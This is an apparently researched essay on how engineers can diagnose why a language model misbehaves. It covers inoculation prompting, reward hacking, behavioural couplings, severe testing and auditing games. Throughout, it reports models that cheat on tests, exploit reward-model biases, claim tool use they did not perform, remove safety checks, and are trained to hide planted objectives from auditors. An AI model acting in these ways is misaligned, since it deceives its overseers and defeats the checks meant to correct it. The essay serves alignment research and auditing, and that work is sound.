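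The UK AI Security Institute got a less clear result. Its models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. When the team trained a small model, Olmo-7B, with six versions of the prompt, misbehavior on two of the tests was highest under prompts meant to inoculate against it. The team later suspected that a training penalty used in that experiment had reduced the spread of misbehavior under all six versions, so the inoculation prompts may have had little left to prevent. The researchers also wondered whether open models have too weak a sense of being a particular assistant to conclude that they are a bad one.

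Another experiment by Jose and Stastny complicates the explanation. Before the model learned to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that portrayed reward hacking as useful to developers because it exposes weak tests. The model came to describe cheating favorably, and it held to this view when the researchers argued against it. Once they learned to cheat, models trained this way were more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or permission, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If a model's beliefs about cheating controlled the spread, the documents should have worked as well as the permission line.

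The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from cheating. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining links cheating with bad character so firmly that the documents could not break the link, and may even have strengthened it. But documents could add a new link. After the model read about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made it favor that style of moral reasoning too. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have broken the original link.

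### Other explanations for why permission works

Permission might have worked for reasons unrelated to the model's character. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes that permission makes the training examples less surprising to the model. Training changes a model only as much as needed to make the examples likely, so if the prompt already makes a behavior likely, training does less to make the model behave that way everywhere.

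Inoculation can work even when the training implies nothing good or bad about the assistant. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, under the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. In another experiment, they first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Training it under the prompt "You are Bob." then prevented it from picking up Spanish in general, though a similar prompt for capital letters worked less well.

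A member of a parallel project combined the surprise and character explanations. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about that project, this researcher wrote that the original theory had been about obedience, meaning that a model given permission to cheat is following instructions when it does. The researcher now thought that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training on them should not strengthen a cheating character. Surprise doesn't explain everything either. Anthropic reports that its own experiments showed only a noisy relationship between how strongly a prompt brings out a behavior and how well it inoculates against it.

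A more skeptical explanation is that the model ties everything it learns to the training prompt. Researchers then test it without that prompt, and the bad behavior seems to have gone. Any fixed prompt would do, whether or not it mentioned the shortcut. The two kinds of explanation predict different results:

| Experiment | If the prompt's meaning matters | If the model ties the behavior to the prompt |
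|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant prompt | Misbehavior still spreads | Misbehavior seems to stop |
| Train with thousands of rewordings of the permission | Misbehavior stops | Misbehavior spreads again |
| Test with the permission present | Some protection remains | Misbehavior returns |

The evidence is mixed on whether a training prompt prevents misbehavior because of its specific content. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a placebo prompt, which closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code. It did not stop the misbehavior from spreading. But Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant prompts sometimes worked. In one of their experiments with insecure code, an irrelevant prompt significantly reduced the misbehavior, and replacing the real prompt with thousands of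 rewordings removed its benefit. Testing a model under a different standard prompt from the one used in training was also enough to make it look better.

On the remaining prediction, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, outperformed placebo prompts, and still gave some protection when the test included the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* describes a case with much less protection. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the prompt came back, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time even when it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% of the time when it had been trained on another model's.

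Riché and Warncke could not say how much of the benefit comes from tying, and thought the share varied greatly from case to case. Anthropic's original result probably depends on tying less than many of the others do, because its models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. In the experiments in *Conditional misalignment*, both of these tended to reduce the hidden misbehavior without removing it.

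### When the side effect has its own cause

A side effect may also be weak evidence about the original failure, because something the model learned long before links it to the fix. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links on purpose. They trained open models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviors. Ducky, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviors.

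After training on the documents alone, neither behavior appeared in more than a trace of the answers. Training on the rubber-duck style alone taught only the style. After training on both, the model also began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three invented characters and two models, the untrained behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers.

They checked that this was not a general effect of further training by teaching the model similar but different behaviors, such as an interest in chemistry in place of quantum mechanics. They also tried a prompt that asked for the trained behavior, with no second round of training. These are the rates for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B:

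| Trained behavior | Untrained behavior | Rate after training on two similar behaviors instead | Rate with only a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 0% and 9% | 56% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 0% and 10% | 47% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 4% and 0% | 45% |

The model could also combine these links. The team added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training only on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. No document had mentioned the style and whisky together, so an engineer searching the training data for a text that connects them would find nothing.

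Suppose the engineers train the flattering chatbot on candid answers, and it stops flattering users but starts telling them that their friends are holding them back. The flattery may have come from a general tendency to please, which the candid examples reduced. Alternatively, the model's training data may have included many stories about a blunt, solitary character, and the candid examples brought out the rest of that character, whatever had caused the flattery. The engineers could test the second explanation by prompting the original chatbot to be candid, without any further training. If it disparages users' friends, the link between candor and disparagement existed before the fix.

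Such links may be harder to form in practice than in these experiments. The documents for the owl character, for instance, described the two preferences as going together, with anyone who lacked one also lacking the other. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether scattered mentions in ordinary pretraining text would have the same effect.

### Side effects that nobody checks

Engineers can weigh only the side effects they look for, and the usual tests may miss important ones. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. Its answers were never misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead. A developer with no reason to test prompts about fishing would have found no side effect, and might have taken that as evidence that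 the recipes weren't the cause.

Another of its experiments bears on Grok's offensive posts. It trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called the model a malicious assistant, which prevented most of the usual spread of misbehavior. It then tested the model with instructions that matched two of the three lines xAI had blamed for the posts, about not fearing to offend people and reflecting the tone of a post. The misbehavior returned at an especially high rate. The same instructions did not provoke it in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. Instructions like Grok's can therefore be harmless in one model and trigger misbehavior in another with a different training history, although these tests used general questions, not hateful threads.

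Wang and colleagues also nearly missed a side effect. They trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks, and studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The researchers had to write new tests to find that both models had become more likely to pretend to have used tools they lacked, and to remove safety checks when that helped them reach a goal.

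Checking more behaviors for side effects also brings more false alarms. Engineers can explain almost any chance change afterwards with some diagnosis, so a change is much stronger evidence if they predicted it.

A real side effect may still have several possible causes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active after training on insecure code, on wrong advice in every subject they tried, and on cheating. It rose even when only 5% of the examples were bad and the model still passed the misalignment test. The feature is therefore a useful early warning, but a developer who didn't know a model's training history could not tell from this feature alone which kind of training had raised it.

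## What evidence would confirm the diagnosis?

Besides fixing the model and watching what happens, engineers who suspect a particular cause can run tests that their diagnosis would probably fail if it were wrong.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls such tests severe. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes her first definition, from 1996, in which a passing result is a severe test of a hypothesis to the extent that the result would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Mayo (2019) adds in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that could have refuted it.

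The engineers with the flattering chatbot tested their diagnosis only weakly. Even if the diagnosis was wrong, their retraining had a 60% chance of stopping the flattery, which left only a 40% chance of exposing the mistake.

A test can be easy to fail without being severe. If the engineers rejected the diagnosis whenever a coin landed tails, they would reject a true diagnosis as often as a false one. Mayo's *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) excludes such tests by counting data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis passes a test that probably would have found it false "just if it is". A severe test would therefore probably reject a wrong diagnosis and pass a right one.

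The likelihood ratio uses the same two probabilities, but Mayo treats finding well-tested claims and finding highly probable ones as separate goals. Suppose one engineer initially gives the thumbs-up diagnosis a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. After a result with a likelihood ratio of 9, the first should raise that to 50% and the second to 93%. They still disagree about how probable the diagnosis is, but they can agree on how hard the test was to pass.

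A test is severe only against the mistakes it could reveal. For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity accurately predicted the positions of most planets. Einstein's theory predicts almost the same positions, so those observations could not have revealed that Newton's theory was wrong. Similarly, the engineers may design tests that clearly distinguish the thumbs-up reward from the gushing example answers as the cause, but miss a cause nobody has thought of.

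### Six ways to test a diagnosis

If a fix changes only the suspected cause, no other part of the fix can have stopped the failure. To test the thumbs-up reward this way, the engineers would return to a copy of the model saved before the reward was added and repeat the rest of the training exactly, without the reward. But dropping one reward signal gives the others more influence. The engineers could instead keep the signal and shuffle it, so that each answer gets a rating that users gave to a different answer. The signal would be as strong as before, but the model could no longer learn from it what users liked. The test requires repeating all of post-training. It may also leave the company without a model it can release, because the fix will fail if the flattery has a second source.

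With a few more runs, engineers can test a sham retraining. If the failure remains, they can rule out the possibility that almost any further training would have stopped it. They can also try the real fix on a healthy model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found a training fix that always removed a planted fault but sometimes also raised the scores of healthy models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had the fault.

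#### Varying the dose

If the thumbs-up reward causes flattery, a stronger reward should cause more of it. The engineers could train four versions of the model with the reward at zero, one third, two thirds and full weight, and might find flattery rates of 1%, 3%, 6% and 9%. A single run without the reward could show little flattery by luck, but if the reward had no effect, four runs would fall in the predicted order only one time in 24.

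Testing each dose of the suspected cause requires a training run, and the result can still mislead. A heavier thumbs-up reward may also make answers longer, and the extra length may be what changes the behavior. If the behavior stays the same across doses, that doesn't refute the diagnosis when the cause is already having its full effect. This may be why adding documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining had so little effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

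Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, varied the training data behind faults that nobody had deliberately introduced. They looked for ordinary behavior that appeared in the wrong context. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The team could not inspect that model's training data, so it studied Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. They used one tool to search for prompts that triggered misplaced behavior and another to look for the pattern in the training data that the model had learned. The first tool found many similar needless contradictions in Tülu 3.

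The team then retrained the model after removing the suspected data, and separately after adding other examples to balance it. Both changes reduced the misplaced behavior. The result from removing the data is better evidence for the diagnosis, because the balancing examples could have helped whatever the source of the behavior was.

#### Putting the cause back

In a reinstatement test, engineers put the suspected cause back to see whether the failure returns. If it does, they can rule out that something else that happened at the same time as the fix stopped the failure. Doctors testing for myasthenia gravis use the same reasoning when a patient's eyelids droop again after a dose of edrophonium wears off. A reinstatement test takes little effort when the suspected cause is a line in a system prompt, because engineers can restore the line in a private copy and replay some conversations.

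A model's training history makes it harder to confirm the cause of a learned behavior. A chatbot retrained to stop flattering users may easily start again, because some of what supported the habit survived the retraining. Engineers can avoid this problem by introducing the suspected cause into a model that never had the fault and checking whether the fault appears.

Adding a suspected cause to a model's training shows that it can produce the failure, but not that it did so in the original model. Insecure code and wrong medical advice can each make a model broadly misaligned, so adding either one would reproduce the misalignment even if the other had caused it originally. The work of Tice and colleagues is only a partial reinstatement test, both because it has this limit and because they added newly written documents rather than the internet text under suspicion. A reinstatement test is therefore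 strongest alongside a test that removes the suspected cause from the original training.

The test can also fail when the diagnosis is true. If the thumbs-up reward produces flattery only in a model that keeps notes about its users, training a model without notes on that reward won't produce flattery. The test also requires engineers to deliberately train a model to misbehave and keep it away from users.

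#### Writing down predictions

Writing predictions down before testing a fix rules out explanations made up after the fact. Predictions take little time to write, but they have to be precise enough to turn out false, such as "flattery about diets will fall by at least half, though none of the new examples mention diets." The prediction "the model will become more candid" is too vague because almost any result would fit it.

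Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and a prediction about the training data helped to explain why. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined five such conversations with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In each one, the translations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was not English. One possible cue in the Russian conversation was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne".

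The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the matching answers in the original language. They later found data with this error.

Finding such an odd mistake in the data is good evidence for the theory, because it probably would not have been there if the theory were wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because a very large dataset contains many kinds of error, and a search for one of them will often turn up a few examples. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that this data caused the language switching. The paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, which fits the evidence better. The team could measure how much the faulty pairs contributed by training the model again without them.

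#### Trying the rival's fix

The engineers could also test a rival diagnosis by trying its fix. If the gushing example answers caused the flattery, replacing them with plain ones should stop it. If the flattery continues, that is strong evidence against the rival diagnosis, as long as the replacement was strong enough to have worked.

Researchers can check whether the rival fix is strong enough by trying it on a small model they have trained to flatter with gushing answers. If retraining on plain answers cures that model but not the chatbot, the failure on the chatbot is evidence against the rival diagnosis. This test takes as much work as any other targeted retraining. It also requires care from people who expect the fix to fail, so a colleague who believes the rival diagnosis should design it.

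### Testing two diagnoses at once

In a medical crossover trial, each patient receives both treatments in sequence, so the effect of the first may not have worn off when the second begins. Developers can avoid this problem by testing each treatment on a separate, identical copy of a model.

Suppose the engineers want to know whether the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward or the gushing example answers. They have a copy of the model saved before either one, and they train five versions:

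1. The original training, repeated without changes.
2. The original training with the thumbs-up ratings shuffled.
3. The original training with plain answers in place of the gushing ones, matched for length.
4. A sham, which shuffles an unrelated reward signal for formatting and replaces an equal number of unrelated example answers.
5. A reinstatement, which takes last year's chatbot, which never flattered, and trains it further with the thumbs-up reward.

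These are the flattery rates that each diagnosis predicts:

| Version | If the reward caused the flattery | If the gushing answers caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Original training repeated | 9% | 9% |
| Thumbs-up ratings shuffled | 1% | 9% |
| Plain answers | 9% | 1% |
| Sham | 9% | 9% |
| Last year's chatbot with the reward | 7% | 1% |

If repeating the original training doesn't produce flattery, the engineers should stop, because they can't test what causes a failure they can't reproduce. Otherwise, they consider the flattery stopped if its rate is below 3%, and they write down how likely each result is. They also consider a third explanation, that the flattery is so fragile that almost any change to the training would remove it.

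| Result | If the reward caused it | If the gushing answers caused it | If almost any change stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the ratings stops the flattery | 85% | 10% | 80% |
| The sham does not stop it | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Plain answers do not stop it | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Last year's chatbot learns to flatter from the reward | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| All four results, if they are independent | 45% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

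Together, the four results are about 159 times as likely under the reward explanation as under the gushing answers explanation, and about 71 times as likely as under the fragile explanation. Suppose the engineers initially give the reward explanation a probability of 30%, the gushing answers 50% and the fragile explanation 20%. When shuffling the ratings stops the flattery, their probability for the reward explanation rises to 55%. The other three results, in the order of the table, raise it to 75%, 93% and 98%.

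After the shuffled ratings worked, the fragile explanation had a probability of 34%. The failed sham cuts that to 10%, which makes the training run useful even though its likelihood ratio between the reward and gushing-answers explanations is 1.

The calculation exaggerates the evidence because the tests are not independent. Suppose the gushing answers did teach the model to flatter, and the thumbs-up reward only amplifies whatever slight tendency to flatter a model already has. Because of that amplification, shuffling the ratings might bring the flattery below 3%, and adding the reward to last year's chatbot might push it above 3%. If, under this diagnosis, adding the reward would succeed 60% of the time after the shuffling had worked, instead of 20%, the ratio between the two diagnoses falls from 159 to about 53, and the belief that the reward is the cause falls from 98% to 96%.

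The tests can share other weaknesses, such as a grader that misses the same kind of flattery in every version. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that AI agents could produce very misleading evidence that a model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive. One reason is that pieces of research share assumptions and methods, and the agents share parameters and training data. According to the paper, researchers who misjudge these connections can reach a wrong overall conclusion even if each piece of evidence is correct. Engineers could reduce the problem by having people grade some of the responses for flattery, or by testing one version on conversations from a different month.

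The dependence matters little in this example. If the gushing answers were the real cause, the reward diagnosis would still pass all four tests less than 1% of the time. In Mayo's terms, the four tests together are a far more severe test than the original retraining.

The engineers could also use the five versions to detect flattery that needs both the reward and the gushing answers, because either fix would then stop it and the sham would not. If neither fix stops it, they would need a sixth version with neither the reward nor the gushing answers, to tell whether either one alone is enough to cause the flattery or neither is involved.

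The design takes 15 training runs, three for each version. The engineers could save money by running the two fixes first, since together they separate the two diagnoses by a ratio of about 45. They could also use smaller models, though a small model may not learn to flatter for the same reasons as a large one.

### How often auditors find a planted cause

Researchers can plant a fault in a model and measure how often people diagnose it correctly. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden problem, and another group investigates the model without being told what the problem is.

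Anthropic's 2025 auditing game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. All of them served one hidden objective, to exploit the biases of the reward model, which scores answers during training. The auditors had to find that objective, so the game tested diagnosis as well as the ability to notice symptoms. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

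People can't play the same game twice, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but when the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

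The agents in that study relied heavily on searching the training data and did much worse without it. In 2026, Anthropic found that agents without the data won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying the model's internal activity. With the tool that had helped explain the language switching, these agents won 12% to 15% of the time.

#### Finding a behavior without finding its cause

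*AuditBench* covers a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, in four ways. They also trained each model not to admit to its behavior. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time, and the most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. An engineer who acts on a diagnosis usually has one guess, so these figures overstate how often the engineer would be right.

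Success rates on *AuditBench* also measure something easier than diagnosis, because the agent only had to name the behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned habits. Agents using it succeeded on 59% of *AuditBench* runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method tested. The researchers also tried it on an open copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. Over 100 questions, the model revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits but never mentioned that it was trying to please the reward model. A developer could have fixed those 16 habits one at a time without learning why the model had them.

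In *AuditBench*, one model became more and more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but some agents mistook it for sycophancy. Training the model not to be sycophantic might well have calmed it down too, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Agents that read such summaries also asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. In half of their runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a wish for self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised.

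Auditors do better when the fault is less well hidden and a person checks the work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher working with an automated agent correctly classified three faulty models and two healthy ones. The agent alone flagged only one of the three faulty models.

#### Planted faults and natural ones

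A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. The training left a trace in the models' internal activity even when they processed unrelated web pages. Amplifying the trace made a model write text much like its training data. An AI agent with access to these traces identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

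The trace seems to come from training on many examples that share one theme, since most of it disappeared when the researchers mixed in unrelated text. A commercial chatbot learns from many kinds of data at once, so a fault caused by one kind may leave no such trace, and tools that do well in auditing games may do worse on real failures.

Planted faults can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the models to hide them. A model that flatters people because of a badly chosen reward hasn't been trained to hide this, and users may notice it within days.

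More importantly for diagnosis, a planted fault has a cause that somebody chose, so an answer is right or wrong. A natural fault may result from several changes together, as the flattery in GPT-4o perhaps did, or from weak influences spread over millions of examples. Anthropic notes that there may be no specific data responsible for a real model's misalignment. In that case, no auditor could win the auditing game by finding the responsible examples.

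These games also don't show how often a diagnosis is right when the fix works. Organizers could measure this by asking each team to stop the misbehavior as well as name its cause. If 20 teams stopped it and 12 of them named the wrong cause, only 40% of the successful fixes would have come with a correct diagnosis. The organizers could then see which kinds of fix most often came with a wrong diagnosis.

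### When a fix is enough

Engineers don't always need a confirmed diagnosis. If a fix works on cases it wasn't built for, lasts, and causes no problems elsewhere, users get a better model whatever the cause was. Doctors prescribe many effective drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this pragmatic position. AI agents tried to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again.

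The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents, and the best method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better on almost all of a set of open-ended conversations not used to select them. When the agents aimed at a single benchmark, their methods did not generalize this way.

Each agent wrote down its method and reasons before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterward. But the process didn't include a diagnosis step. The evaluation scored only how the model behaved and whether it kept its general abilities, so an agent with a mistaken theory and a good method would have scored highest.

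The agents also used much the same method whatever the model's history. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they took from the existing literature. Some methods also worked on models from other developers. For example, a treatment for power-seeking that agents developed on a Llama model from Meta worked on a Phi model from Microsoft, which had been trained differently. A method that works across models is useful partly because it doesn't depend on where the failure came from, so its success is very weak evidence about the cause.

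Repeating the search for each new model could be cheap. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computers for training, while 15 full runs of a chatbot's post-training could be very expensive. In an early test on a larger model, an agent used only about 2,400 training examples to close 65% of the gap between an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and a perfect safety score. The released model closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

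Chen and colleagues list several limits of the pragmatic position. The method needs a benchmark, so it can't help with a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. They tested only ten failures and a few general abilities, so a method may have caused damage they didn't test for. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters if such training caused the failure, because the company will probably do more of it.

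Knowing the cause is most useful when it would otherwise carry over to the next model, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5. If Anthropic had only trained Claude to answer in the language of the prompt, the faulty translations would have stayed in its data for later models to learn from. Murray and colleagues found that many misplaced behaviors came from a simple imbalance in one batch of training data, which a developer can correct a single time for all future models.

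The right diagnosis can also keep developers from discarding useful data. If the gushing answers caused the chatbot's flattery, dropping the thumbs-up ratings would throw away information about what users need, and next year's model would still learn to flatter from those answers.
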